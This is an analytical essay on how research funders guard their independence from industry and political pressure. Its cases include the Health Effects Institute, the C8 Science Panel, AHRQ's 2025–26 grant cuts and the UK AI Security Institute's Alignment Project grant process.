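In the late 1970s the EPA and American carmakers were fighting over exhaust limits, and neither side trusted the other's studies. In 1977, Congress required the agency to ban any new vehicle or part it found to threaten public health, and required carmakers to show that their products did not. Terry Keating of the EPA tells this history in Guston, Clark and colleagues' *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2000). The carmakers now needed evidence the agency would believe. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker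 Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded both sides to pay for an independent institute, which opened in 1980.

A law like this would give the maker in the solvent example a financial reason to pay for research. In that example, a £2 million study left the maker £22 million worse off on average, because sales would continue if nobody looked for harm. Suppose instead that the regulator will ban the solvent unless a study it trusts finds no harm. The maker would then lose £200 million without a study but £22 million on average with one, so paying for the study would leave it £178 million better off on average. The maker would also have a reason to want an independent study, because the regulator would ignore one that the maker had controlled.

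Twenty-four car and engine makers were sharing the institute's costs with the EPA by 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986). Around 2000, each side gave about $3 million a year. The EPA and the main industry sponsors approve the board's members, but the board appoints the scientific committees without consulting either. The first board had enough standing to make this independence credible. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired it, and its members included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs.

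Greenbaum (2022), writing as the institute's president, describes its rules in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*. One committee selects studies by open competition and oversees them. A separate committee reviews each final report and writes a critique, which the institute publishes with the report whether or not the study found harm. He says the institute never takes positions on policy, because the board worried that people would read later results as support for a position the institute had already taken.

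Sponsors have a say in the questions. The Health Effects Institute consults them, along with scientists and other groups, when it draws up a research plan every five years, and they renew their funding based on that plan. The research committee makes the final decision on priorities, according to the institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025). But because the committee depends on renewal, it has some reason to avoid questions that neither sponsor wants to ask.

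### The Six Cities reanalysis

In 1997 the EPA set new limits on fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across), relying partly on two cohort studies. Harvard's Six Cities Study had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The American Cancer Society's study had followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989, and the equivalent difference was 17 per cent.

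Critics argued that the researchers might not have allowed enough for smoking or inactive lifestyles, and that a few years of pollution readings could not represent long-term exposure. Some members of Congress and industry wanted to see the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. In April 1997 Harvard asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis and offered full access to the data, and the American Cancer Society did the same. According to EPA grant records, the agency, Congress and industry had also requested the project. A similar dispute later arose over Columbia's data on chlorpyrifos, but it ended differently.

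Each side had reasons to accept the institute as referee. Industry paid about half its budget and had helped approve its board, and the reanalysts would be free to find serious errors. Harvard and the Cancer Society kept ownership of their data. The institute had already reanalysed studies of air pollution and daily deaths, so people could judge it on its record.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute chose its experts. The board appointed a panel of nine and excluded anyone who had worked on either of the studies being reanalyzed. It did not automatically exclude people who had spoken publicly about the new limits, but it considered what they had said and how. An advisory board with experts from industry, government, universities and campaign groups commented on the plan.

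Thirteen teams from North America and Europe applied to do the work. The panel checked whether the best of them had close ties to the original researchers, had helped write the EPA's scientific case, or had done research meant to advance a position on the limits. It recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team had to keep the data in a secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments but took no part in the analysis.

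Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first checked the original work. Auditors compared a sample of the data with the underlying records and found a few errors, but correcting them made little difference. The team then recalculated the main results and got 28 per cent for the Six Cities Study and 18 per cent for the Cancer Society's, almost the same as the published figures.

The next stage was to see whether other reasonable methods would make the link disappear. Some changes had little effect, such as taking account of physical activity, lung function and marital status. Others weakened the link:

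- Particle levels had fallen during the Six Cities Study. Allowing for this made the link much smaller, though it was still statistically significant.
- Cities near each other tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so 154 cities provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The link shrank when the team adjusted for this in the Cancer Society's data, but it did not vanish.
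- Sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes from burning coal and oil, had its own link with deaths. Including it in the calculation reduced the apparent effect of fine particles.

The Cancer Society's figures for sulphate, a component of fine particles, were about 50 per cent too high, and correcting them made the estimated risks slightly larger.

The EPA could now answer the charge that the studies were unreliable, and its critics had evidence that fine particles might not be solely to blame. The institute's reviewers warned against giving too much weight to the adjustment for neighbouring cities, because fine particles drift across whole regions and the adjustment may have removed part of their real effect. They also stressed that no single study of this kind can prove that pollution causes deaths.

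The report came out in July 2000, more than three years after Harvard's request. The EPA had already set its limits by then, but the institute had timed the project for the next review of them. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* credits the original findings, which many later studies confirmed, with leading to stricter guidelines.

### Complaints about the institute

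Much of the favourable evidence about the institute comes from people close to it. Greenbaum ran it, and Keating later managed one of the EPA's grants to it. The National Academy of Sciences, which reviewed it from outside in 1993, was less enthusiastic and judged the research high in quality but too often late or of limited relevance to decisions. The Academy recommended finding sponsors beyond the car industry and relaxing the insistence on equal funding. The institute then widened its board and its subject matter, and began doing reanalyses.

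There is little sign that industry money has made the Health Effects Institute suppress awkward results. RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects* describes an institute study of 68.5 million older Americans, which found a higher risk of death even at particle levels below the legal limit. The institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) highlights another study, which found that national limits on exhaust fumes had probably reduced harm to newborns. Carmakers might not have paid for either study on their own.

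The institute's finances are a bigger worry. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018) records a grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, and EPA's *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* records the same sum for the next five years. The second grant was due to end in March 2025. The next one began in September and is worth only $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a database of federal awards. That is $3 million a year, what the agency was paying around 2000, before 25 years of inflation. Equal funding could make the cut worse, because if carmakers give only as much as the EPA, the institute loses two dollars for every dollar the agency withdraws.

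### Italy's charge on drug promotion

Unlike carmakers, drug companies in Italy must pay for independent research. In 2005 the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) started a research programme financed by a 5 per cent charge on what each company spends promoting its drugs. A company owes the same amount whatever the agency decides to study, and can reduce it only by spending less on promotion.

AIFA's *Independent clinical research* explains that the programme is for Italian researchers whose studies have no commercial purpose. The programme pays for comparisons between medicines, which would include the trial of drugs A and B, and for research on orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases.

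The agency approved 151 studies in its first three calls for proposals, from 2005 to 2007, at a cost of about €78 million, or about €520,000 each on average. PCORI awarded much more, $18.2 million, for its trial of aspirin doses. Small grants can pay for useful work on rare diseases or for reviews of existing evidence, but they are less likely to be enough to show which of two common drugs is better.

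Some of the projects were still bold. The AIFA list for the 2008 call includes a €50,000 review of vaccines against human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. The researchers were to compare the conclusions of independent and industry-funded analyses. A vaccine maker would be unlikely to commission that project, yet any that promoted its products in Italy was helping to pay for the programme.

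The levy did not ensure that researchers finished or published their studies. GIMBE, an Italian foundation that promotes evidence-based medicine, examined the programme's output with the agency and caused a row by calling some of the spending waste. In *La ricerca indipendente?* (2016), Cartabellotta of GIMBE defended the term. The joint study had counted a grant as waste when other scientists got no results from it, because the researchers had either stopped early or finished without publishing. He stressed that GIMBE had never questioned the need for the programme.

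The definition is harsh on trials that researchers stopped for a good reason, such as harm to patients, but fair to finished trials that nobody published, because keeping companies away from the results achieves little if other scientists never see them. The Health Effects Institute avoids this problem by requiring a full final report and publishing it itself.

The programme was also on hold by June 2016. Companies' obligation to pay did not require the agency to keep inviting proposals. Cartabellotta said that month that the study was meant to offer advice for when the programme resumed.

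### DuPont and the C8 Science Panel

DuPont made Teflon near Parkersburg, West Virginia, for about 50 years, using a chemical called PFOA, or C8. *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (Steenland, 2020) describes how the factory released PFOA into the air and the Ohio River, and how it eventually reached local drinking water. Residents sued, and in February 2005 a West Virginia court approved a settlement covering about 80,000 people who had used the contaminated water for at least a year.

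Under the settlement, DuPont paid for research that it did not control. An independent company, Brookmar, ran a survey from August 2005 to July 2006. The company collected interviews, questionnaires and blood samples from about 69,000 people, according to *The C8 Science Panel*, a page by HPCBD, a law firm that represents residents. Participation was very high, and the survey gave researchers far more data than they could normally get from one exposed community.

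Lawyers for the residents and for DuPont then jointly chose three epidemiologists as the Science Panel (West Virginia University's *Science Panel* gives its terms). For each disease, the panel had to decide whether there was a "probable link" with C8. The settlement defined this to mean that exposure had more likely than not contributed to the disease. Neither side could later replace this question with one that suited it better.

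The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) found a probable link with testicular and kidney cancer but not with any other cancer the panel considered. The full list in HPCBD's *C8 Science Panel Probable Link Findings* adds four conditions: ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, high blood pressure in pregnancy and high cholesterol.

Harry Deitzler, a lawyer for the residents, says in *Study: Probable Link Between Teflon Chemical And Cancer* that these findings required DuPont to spend up to $235 million on residents' medical monitoring. People with one of the six conditions could also seek compensation.

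"More probable than not" is a legal standard, and scientists often want stronger evidence before saying that a chemical causes a disease. Even by that standard, the panel rejected links with 19 types of cancer and with adult-onset diabetes. It would have had trouble convincing people of those negative findings if DuPont alone had picked its members, or of the positive ones if the residents had.

### California's cigarette tax

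In 1988 Californians voted for Proposition 99, which added a 25-cent tax to each pack of cigarettes and reserved 5 per cent of the revenue, or $12.5 million for every billion packs sold, for research on tobacco-related disease. The University of California runs the resulting Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program, and California's Health and Safety Code section 104500 requires it to award the money on scientific merit.

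Tobacco companies had no say in the grants made by the Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program, which funded work well beyond studies of how smoking causes disease. Its grant priorities include "Industry Influence/Policy" (Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program, 2015). An earlier grant supported research for a history of the fight over tobacco in California, which drew on the companies' internal documents.

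The industry could still try to reduce the money. SF Weekly's *Opening Pandora's Box* (1999) reports that a lawsuit turned up evidence of a secret industry plan, dating from 1988, to subvert the new law, Proposition 99, and protect cigarette sales in California. The companies had a strong motive, because the law also paid for a large anti-smoking campaign. By one estimate, the campaign had cost them sales of about 1.6 billion packs, worth $2.1 billion, by June 1994.

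California's *Revenue and Taxation Code section 30122* limits the tax money to a list of purposes, but the list includes medical care for people who cannot afford it, and by the mid-1990s the governor and legislature had moved $280 million from anti-smoking education and research to medical services. In the 1994–95 budget, research received 0.8 per cent of the revenue, less than a sixth of the share that voters had approved. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, the American Lung Association and the American Cancer Society sued to stop the diversion and won, though the governor appealed.

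Evidence that the industry planned this diversion does not show how much of it the industry caused. Legislators had good reasons of their own to fund care for the poor, which helps patients immediately. The people whom research might help are harder to identify and may not benefit for decades. A later tobacco tax gives the university a further 5 per cent share for medical research. According to *Laws, Regulations, and Annotations*, published by the state's tax department, this money must supplement the original research programme.

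### What made the firewalls hold

Both sides approved the appointees to the Health Effects Institute and the C8 panel and then had no further control, an arrangement that worked well. Either side could block a biased appointment, which made the results harder to dismiss later. But the method needs two organised opponents. If carmakers and the EPA had wanted the same answer, their joint approval would not have protected anyone else. In Italy and California, a public body chose the research by itself, so people had to trust that body.

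When payment is compulsory, a company cannot punish an unwelcome finding by withdrawing its money. The carmakers have kept paying since 1980 but can reconsider every five years, an option that neither companies subject to a levy nor the insurers that pay PCORI's fee have. But levy money passes through government, and both levies here proved vulnerable there. A stronger law would have barred legislators from spending the research share on anything else and required the agency to invite proposals at fixed intervals.

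A levy also ties the research budget to whatever the government taxes. If Californians halve their smoking, the tobacco programme loses half its income from Proposition 99, although many people will still fall ill from cigarettes they smoked decades earlier. Italy's fund would also shrink if companies spent less on promotion.

DuPont's obligation had neither weakness, because a court had approved it and no legislature had to release the money. It was the strictest of the four arrangements, but it covered one chemical in one area and came only after residents had drunk contaminated water and sued.

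## What happens when a public funder's work offends powerful people?

A court order protected the C8 panel, but most public funders depend on politicians, who also hear from people offended by the research. In the mid-1990s the US Congress cut two programmes, one on medical treatments and one on gun violence, after determined lobbying against their findings. Since 2025 the executive branch has halted most grants from one health research agency and moved to close the EPA's research office.

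Such cuts are not always retaliation, meaning an attempt to punish or prevent unwelcome findings. Voters elect governments partly to decide how to spend public money, and a new government may reasonably prefer other topics. Whether a cut is legal doesn't determine whether it is retaliation, because Congress can lawfully punish an agency through its budget, and a department can break the law by withholding money for reasons unrelated to the findings.

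### The agency that questioned back surgery

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in 1989 to find out which treatments work and to publish guidelines for doctors. One of its early subjects was spinal fusion, an operation that joins two or more bones of the spine, often with metal screws, to stop them moving against each other. In 1992 an agency-funded team at the University of Washington reviewed 47 studies of the operation. The proportion of patients with a satisfactory result ranged from 16 to 95 per cent, and none of the studies was a randomised trial.

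Two years later, a panel of 23 experts, chaired by an orthopaedic surgeon, wrote the agency's guideline on acute back pain. The panel said that most people recover within about a month with little treatment, and that few need surgery in the first three months.

The North American Spine Society, which represents back surgeons, attacked the Washington team's methods. A back surgeon founded a lobby group, the Center for Patient Advocacy, which urged Congress to end the agency's funding. Sofamor Danek, a maker of screws for spinal fusion, sued to stop the guideline, arguing that the panel had broken the rules for federal advisory committees. The courts rejected the claim, but in 1995 the new Republican majority in the House of Representatives tried to abolish the agency. The agency survived, but its budget was cut by more than a fifth.

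The surgeons and the company plainly objected to the findings, but it is harder to say how much of the cut they caused. House Republicans were looking for agencies to close that year, and many associated this one with President Clinton's failed health reform. Much of the public account of the campaign also comes from one of its targets, Richard Deyo, who led the Washington team.

The agency stopped writing guidelines in 1996, after publishing 19. It began paying outside centres to review evidence for medical societies and others to use in their own guidelines. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dropping the word "policy" from its name. The law that later set up PCORI kept it out of guideline writing too.

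Surgeons could fairly reply that a lack of trials did not prove that fusion failed. A Swedish trial in 2001 later found that fusion helped people with chronic back pain more than ordinary physiotherapy did. A Norwegian trial in 2003 and a British trial funded by the Medical Research Council in 2005 found little advantage over intensive rehabilitation. These mixed results showed that the question had deserved proper trials. American surgeons kept operating while researchers ran them, and the rate of lumbar fusion more than tripled between 1990 and 2001.

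### A rule against advocating gun control

The CDC's injury centre funded research on gun violence in the early 1990s. In one study, Arthur Kellermann and colleagues compared homes where someone had been killed with similar homes nearby. They reported in 1993 that keeping a gun at home was associated with almost three times the risk of homicide there. Critics objected that the danger may have come first, since people who feel threatened may buy guns for protection. This is a real weakness of such studies, although the researchers adjusted for several other risks, including illicit drug use and previous violence in the home.

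The National Rifle Association and its allies in Congress also accused the CDC of political bias. They had some evidence. In 1994, the official in charge of the CDC's work on violence had told a newspaper that he wanted the public to see guns as dirty and deadly, the way it had come to see cigarettes. A research funder that appears to have chosen its policy in advance gives opponents a reason to distrust its results.

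In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, named after Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas. It barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took $2.6 million from the budget of the CDC's injury centre, the amount the centre had spent on gun research the year before, and reserved it for research on brain injuries. The matching amounts are strong evidence of retaliation, because a Congress worried only about advocacy could have banned it without moving the money.

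The amendment did not forbid research, but it did not define advocacy either. If a study found that a licensing law reduced murders, Congress might treat publishing that result as promoting gun control. Officials had also just seen what Congress could do to their budget.

Some invented figures show how strong the effect can be. An official who runs a $40 million programme is considering a gun study that costs $500,000. There is a 5 per cent chance that Congress will call the study advocacy and cut the programme's budget by a quarter. The expected loss is $500,000, as much as the study itself costs, and the official can avoid it by funding a less controversial study, such as one on bicycle helmets. A clear rule would have reduced the 5 per cent risk to nearly zero for any study it permitted.

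By 2012 the CDC was spending only about $100,000 a year on gun research. The New York Times reported in 2011 that the agency asked researchers it funded to warn it before they published anything about firearms, and that it passed the warnings on to the National Rifle Association as a courtesy, though no law required this.

David Stark and Nigam Shah estimated in 2017 that gun violence research received about $22 million in federal funding between 2004 and 2015. It would have received $1.4 billion if funding had followed the number of deaths, as it roughly did for other leading causes of death. Deaths are a crude guide to what research is worth, but that doesn't explain a sixtyfold gap. California and private donors later paid for some of the missing research.

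Later events suggest that fear and lack of money had done more than the amendment's wording to hold back gun research. Congress extended similar wording to the NIH for fiscal 2012, yet the NIH invited proposals on violence, including gun violence, from 2013 until early 2017. President Obama told the CDC to resume gun research in 2013, but Congress gave it no money to do so. In 2018 legislators stated on the record that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. They then provided $25 million for fiscal 2020, which the CDC and the NIH shared equally, and research resumed with the amendment still in force. Dickey had changed his mind by 2012, when he called for more research in an article written with the official whose remarks had annoyed the CDC's critics.

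### AHRQ's lapsed grants

AHRQ kept a lower profile after its narrow escape, mostly funding research on patient safety and on how hospitals and clinics deliver care, but that did not protect it in 2025. About half of the roughly 300 staff it had at the start of the year resigned after an early warning of cuts, and the government fired another 111 on 1 April, according to KFF Health News' *What's Lost*. *What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026), by FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reports that nearly all the staff who handled outside grants lost their jobs and that the panels that review proposals stopped meeting.

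The agency usually approves a grant for three to five years but pays it one year at a time, so officials could halt a study simply by not making the next payment. Many researchers heard nothing for months. On 15 July 2026 the agency sent 150 letters telling them that it would not continue their awards. In *Non-Continuation of AHRQ Research and Training Awards*, Cope used federal grant records to trace what had happened. The typical letter arrived 349 days after the money had stopped, and about $94 million of the awards remained unspent. Another 50 awards had lapsed without a letter, and only 36 of the awards due for renewal had received any money for fiscal 2026.

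Cope works for AcademyHealth, a professional body for health services researchers that campaigns for the agency and so has an interest in the dispute. But the counts come from public records that others can check, and Cope acknowledges that late government reporting could make the number of unfunded awards look too high.

The cuts halted studies already under way. Eric Roberts of the University of Pennsylvania was studying how to improve care for people enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid, who account for about a third of the two programmes' spending. Roberts received two of the project's five years of funding and had to lay off a researcher as the team prepared to study new federal changes, according to Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies*. The cuts also affect future research, because 64 of the 150 awards supported training, careers or research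 centres. Nora Becker, a doctor at the University of Michigan whose award paid for time away from patients, had never heard of anyone losing a career award this way, according to NOTUS's *Trump Administration Cuts Off Health Care Research Grants Without Warning*.

### Did the new priorities explain the cuts?

In most of the letters, the agency said it was shifting resources to its current priorities, including patient safety, antibiotic resistance, digital health tools, artificial intelligence, nutrition and autism. Cope found that at least 52 of the 134 awards given this explanation already dealt with one of those priorities.

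One was a 40-hospital trial of ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotics when patients go home. In the same period, the agency restored funding to another antibiotic overuse study with almost the same title, and seven of the 36 awards it continued were about using antibiotics more carefully.

An agency that favours patient safety doesn't have to fund every study of it. It may drop a weak project to make room for a better one, but someone has to compare the two first. Federal rules call for officials to consider each project's progress, management and budget. Cope found identical wording in letters about very different studies, and no record that anyone had assessed the projects individually.

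In late March 2026 the agency also cancelled its remaining open grant competitions, although an agency that wanted more research on autism or nutrition would normally invite proposals on those topics. *Trump Quietly Gutted Agency Best-Known for Work on Curbing Hospital Infections* (Allen, 2026) reported that the agency had not issued a new grant in over a year and had spent less than $15 million of that year's $345 million on grants. Some of the rest may have funded work that the administration preferred. Senators asked in September about AHRQ money that had moved to other agencies, according to AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Funding Questions, Preventive Care, and the Evidence Needed* (2026).

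All this makes the official explanation unconvincing, but it does not show that the cuts were retaliation. Nobody has identified a finding that provoked them, the way the back-pain work provoked cuts in the 1990s. The health department also cut funding outside AHRQ, terminating 1,392 NIH awards by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). A general drive to shrink government would produce much the same pattern.

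Some signs suggest hostility to the agency's work. A former employee said in Roll Call's *‘Nobody answers’* (2026) that the director, Roger Klein, often called existing projects "worthless". The health department disputed such accounts of Klein's leadership and told AJMC (2026) that the agency was strengthening its grants process. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 described the agency's digital health work as harmful, although the July letters listed digital health tools as a priority.

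In the clearest case of political interference, the agency removed an article from its patient safety website because the article mentioned a higher risk of suicide among LGBTQ people. One of the two authors refused to delete the reference, and both sued. This shows that officials objected to a politically awkward statement, but it doesn't explain why an antibiotics trial lost its funding.

### Was it legal?

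The Society of General Internal Medicine and another group of primary care researchers sued in August 2025 over the halt in grants. The agency began paying for ongoing projects just before a court hearing. *After Lawsuit, Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Resumes Issuing Grants*, published by Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent the researchers, reports 35 awards worth more than $20 million after 10 September. At the end of September, the court ordered the agency to preserve $70 million that would otherwise have expired.

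In *Reply in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the government's lawyers argue that publicly known facts contradict the claim that the agency shut down its grant programme. The September awards do show that the programme had not stopped completely, but their timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced them.

The health department also distinguishes between terminating a grant and declining to continue it. This matters because a federal judge has limited the government's power to terminate grants over a change in priorities alone, News From The States reported. The department's argument is reasonable, since the agency's regulations say that an award does not commit the government to later payments. Cope replies that the agency still had to follow those regulations in making each decision. Federal rules also define termination as ending an award before its planned end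 date, except when money is unavailable, and all 150 awards had time left.

GAO's *Application of Impoundment Control Act to the Availability of Funds for Grants*, a legal decision of 7 October 2026, concluded that the department could not leave the money unspent. Congress had given AHRQ a lump sum for fiscal 2025, so the agency could have ignored the instructions in committee reports and moved the whole sum to other permitted research topics. But the 1974 Impoundment Control Act lets a president withhold money only in limited circumstances and after notifying Congress, and the department had withheld AHRQ's funds without notifying it.

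The decision distinguishes lawfully changing priorities from unlawfully refusing to spend, and AHRQ did the latter in fiscal 2025. The decision doesn't by itself release any money or settle the researchers' lawsuit. In August, the researchers asked to add claims about the July 2026 letters to that lawsuit.

### The case for political control

Supporters of closer political oversight argue that voters elect an administration to carry out its policies, and that research spending should follow those policies. Peer reviewers can judge whether a study is well designed, but they have no special authority to decide whether the public needs research on autism more than research on hospital billing. Scientists also have careers and favourite subjects to protect, and left to themselves, they often overlook what patients want. Even AcademyHealth's *Non-Continuation of AHRQ Research and Training Awards*,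 a summary of Cope's findings, accepts that the agency has the right to set its priorities.

Critics had also complained for years that AHRQ duplicated other agencies' work. House appropriators proposed abolishing it in 2012 and again in 2015, and President Trump's budget for fiscal 2018 proposed moving its work to the NIH. Duplication is a fair concern, because the NIH also funds some research on how to deliver care. But merging two programmes would mean transferring useful studies to the one that remained, and the antibiotics trial wasn't transferred.

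A government can change its research priorities without wasting what it has already spent. It can publish the new priorities for comment, invite proposals on them, and let existing studies finish unless a review finds that one isn't worth completing. AHRQ issued its new priorities without public comment, according to AcademyHealth. The slower approach means an incoming administration spends much of its first term paying for its predecessor's choices, which its supporters may find hard to accept.

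### The EPA's research office

The EPA announced in July 2025 that it would eliminate its Office of Research and Development, which had about 1,500 staff at the start of that year and had helped pay for the children's centres. The agency moved some of its scientists to the offices that write regulations and others to a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, which is part of the office of the EPA's administrator, a political appointee.

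The agency said that the change would bring research closer to its legal duties, and that its wider staff cuts would save about $749 million. The first argument has some merit, since research that arrives after a regulator has decided is of little use. But the old office was also kept separate from the regulators for a reason, since scientists who work for the people writing a rule may find it harder to report that the rule is too weak or too strict.

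The office also assessed the dangers of individual chemicals, and regulators used its assessments to set limits. Chemical companies had wanted to end this programme for years. The National Academies, which had no commercial stake in it, also found serious faults in its draft assessment of formaldehyde in 2011. The companies' opposition suggests a possible motive for retaliation, but it doesn't prove that the office was closed for that reason, and the closure also affected research on subjects ranging from drinking water to wildfire smoke. The evidence of retaliation is weaker than in the gun case, where Congress cut exactly the sum that had paid for the offending research.

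### Why did PCORI keep going?

PCORI went on making awards while AHRQ's stopped. PCORI's dedicated trust fund may not fully explain the difference, because AHRQ gets part of that fund too. A fifth of the fund's money goes to the health secretary, who passes some of it to AHRQ, and 16 of the 150 lost awards were funded from this share.

| | Source of money | Who controls the awards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
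| Most AHRQ awards | Annual budget from Congress | Health department | 134 received letters ending them |
| AHRQ's 16 training centres | PCORI's trust fund | Health department | All 16 ended |
| PCORI | The same trust fund | A nonprofit with its own board | New awards continued |

The 16 centres trained researchers who work inside health systems to study and improve care there. The University of Minnesota's centre, which had won $5 million over five years, produced a tool that searches health records for early signs of bipolar disorder. The agency gave the centres a different explanation from the one it gave everyone else. It said no money was available because it had cancelled their programme and the contract that funded them.

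Cope points out that money in the trust fund stays available until someone spends it, and that the agency had created the shortage itself by cancelling the contract. If so, the trust fund protected the money but could not keep the research going. A later administration may still be able to spend the money on similar work, but the centres will have lost their staff by then.

The comparison suggests that legal separation from the department mattered more than the source of the money. The health secretary could cancel AHRQ's contracts and dismiss the people who ran its grants. PCORI employs its own staff and signs its own contracts, and the head of GAO appoints most of its board. But this is only one comparison, with 16 awards in the middle row, and the administration may have been less interested in stopping PCORI. Nobody yet knows how well PCORI's independence would withstand a determined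 attempt to stop it.

Separation from the department would have helped little in the two 1990s cases, because Congress made those cuts. Congress can also repair some of the damage. AcademyHealth's *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (November 2026) reported that a Senate committee had proposed about $330 million for AHRQ, along with instructions to maintain a working grant programme and enough staff. Much of that language isn't binding. PCORI has firmer guarantees in its own statute, but Congress must vote again for its trust fund to continue after fiscal 2029.

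## What do government AI safety grant programmes fund, and who decides?

Government grants for AI safety research are only a few years old, so it is too early to judge most of them by their results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI systems and funds outside research on their risks, has published detailed rules for its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project. The project gave about £27 million to 60 studies on alignment, which is research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend. AISI set the agenda and turned down most applicants before any independent panel met. Four companies that build or sell AI helped fund the project, and the grants mostly address problems that those companies also want solved. None of AISI's three grant programmes focuses on how AI products affect their users over several years.

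### AISI's smaller programmes

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on what could go wrong as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids come to rely on AI. The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 to universities and non-profits in any country. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on subjects such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund at £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 grants.

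According to AISI's *Grants*, Challenge Fund proposals should offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This test of additionality is not strict, because every applicant has a reason to claim that the work depends on the grant. The Alignment Project's selection criteria do not include this test, although it did ask applicants to explain why they needed its money. AISI could learn more by checking later how many rejected projects went ahead anyway.

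### How 800 applications became 60 grants

The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and gave applicants six weeks. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explain how it planned to choose among them:

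1. AISI published its research priorities under two broad aims. One was to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and the other was to design systems that do not attempt them.
2. Applicants sent an outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget.
3. AISI checked who was eligible. Its Research Sponsors, experts assigned to oversee projects, then judged each outline on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. A proposal had to pass on all five.
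4. Shortlisted applicants spent three or four weeks improving their plans and budgets with a Research Sponsor.
5. A separate panel of experts reviewed the full proposals. Research Sponsors could not sit on it, in case they favoured projects they had helped to write.
6. A selection board, which AISI later called a moderation board, made the final decisions.

AISI shortlisted about one in eight proposals, 101 in total, and funded 60 of them. Most rejections came in step three, before the independent panel saw any proposals.

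Staff had little time for the first reading, because AISI planned to tell applicants the result one week after the deadline, and 800 full-length outlines come to nearly a million words. The reading may have taken longer than planned, since AISI announced the winners in February 2026 after planning to make decisions by November. A quick first reading can remove proposals that are badly written or off topic. It is less reliable for an unfamiliar question from another field, which a specialist may need more than a few minutes to appreciate.

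The project also has seven expert advisers, who help guide its research focus. They include Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the three grants AISI described in its announcement. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, and AISI does not describe the advisers as choosing the grants. It told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. Publishing a record of who stepped aside from which decisions would let others check that it did.

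### Where could an outsider add a question?

The Alignment Project mixes commissioned and responsive funding, because AISI sets the subject and researchers propose the questions within it. AISI's *Our priority research areas* also invites proposals on questions not on its list, as long as they serve the two aims. The rules are fairly open to researchers from other fields. Projects could be non-technical, and people without a university post could apply and find a host organisation later. The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists.

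People who were not researchers had no obvious way to put a question to AISI. Suppose a teacher notices pupils confiding in a chatbot every night and wants to know what a few years of this does to them. For AISI to fund a study, the teacher would have to find a research team willing to propose it, and the team would have to show that it fell within the two aims. The guidance has no equivalent of the National Toxicology Program's public nominations or the NIHR's commissioning briefs.

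AISI admits that some areas of its list have more detail than others, mostly because it or its collaborators had already worked on them. It referred applicants to the problem lists of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit whose chief executive is one of the project's advisers, for further ideas. This advice was practical because the companies know a great deal about where current methods fail, but applicants who followed it would mostly find questions that AI developers already considered worth asking.

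Applicants rejected at the first stage received no individual feedback, so they cannot tell whether AISI found their question less useful than others or decided it was outside the programme's scope. This difference matters under the standard for undone science set out earlier.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business back the Alignment Project, alongside public bodies and philanthropists. Amazon's contribution at the launch was up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI joined in February 2026, when the fund grew from £15 million to £27 million. Its $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) made up nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total. AISI's announcement does not give figures for Anthropic or Microsoft.

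OpenAI writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not "influence the existing process" of selection and only increases the number of projects the fund can support. This is believable because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI announced its grant. A non-profit, Renaissance Philanthropy, also helps administer the money.

The application guidance allows each funder to review and score proposals by its own criteria, so we cannot assume that every backer stayed out of the selection. AISI wrote that rule months before OpenAI joined, though, and OpenAI may never have used it.

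AISI could settle the question by publishing documents it presumably has. The average grant is about £450,000, so OpenAI's money paid for roughly 12 projects. The panel's ranking from before OpenAI joined would show whether the extra projects were the next 12 on the list. AISI would also need to show which funder paid for which project, any scores that funders gave, and the terms of OpenAI's grant. If a project ranked high and then lost its place, AISI would need to explain why, especially if the project might have embarrassed a funder.

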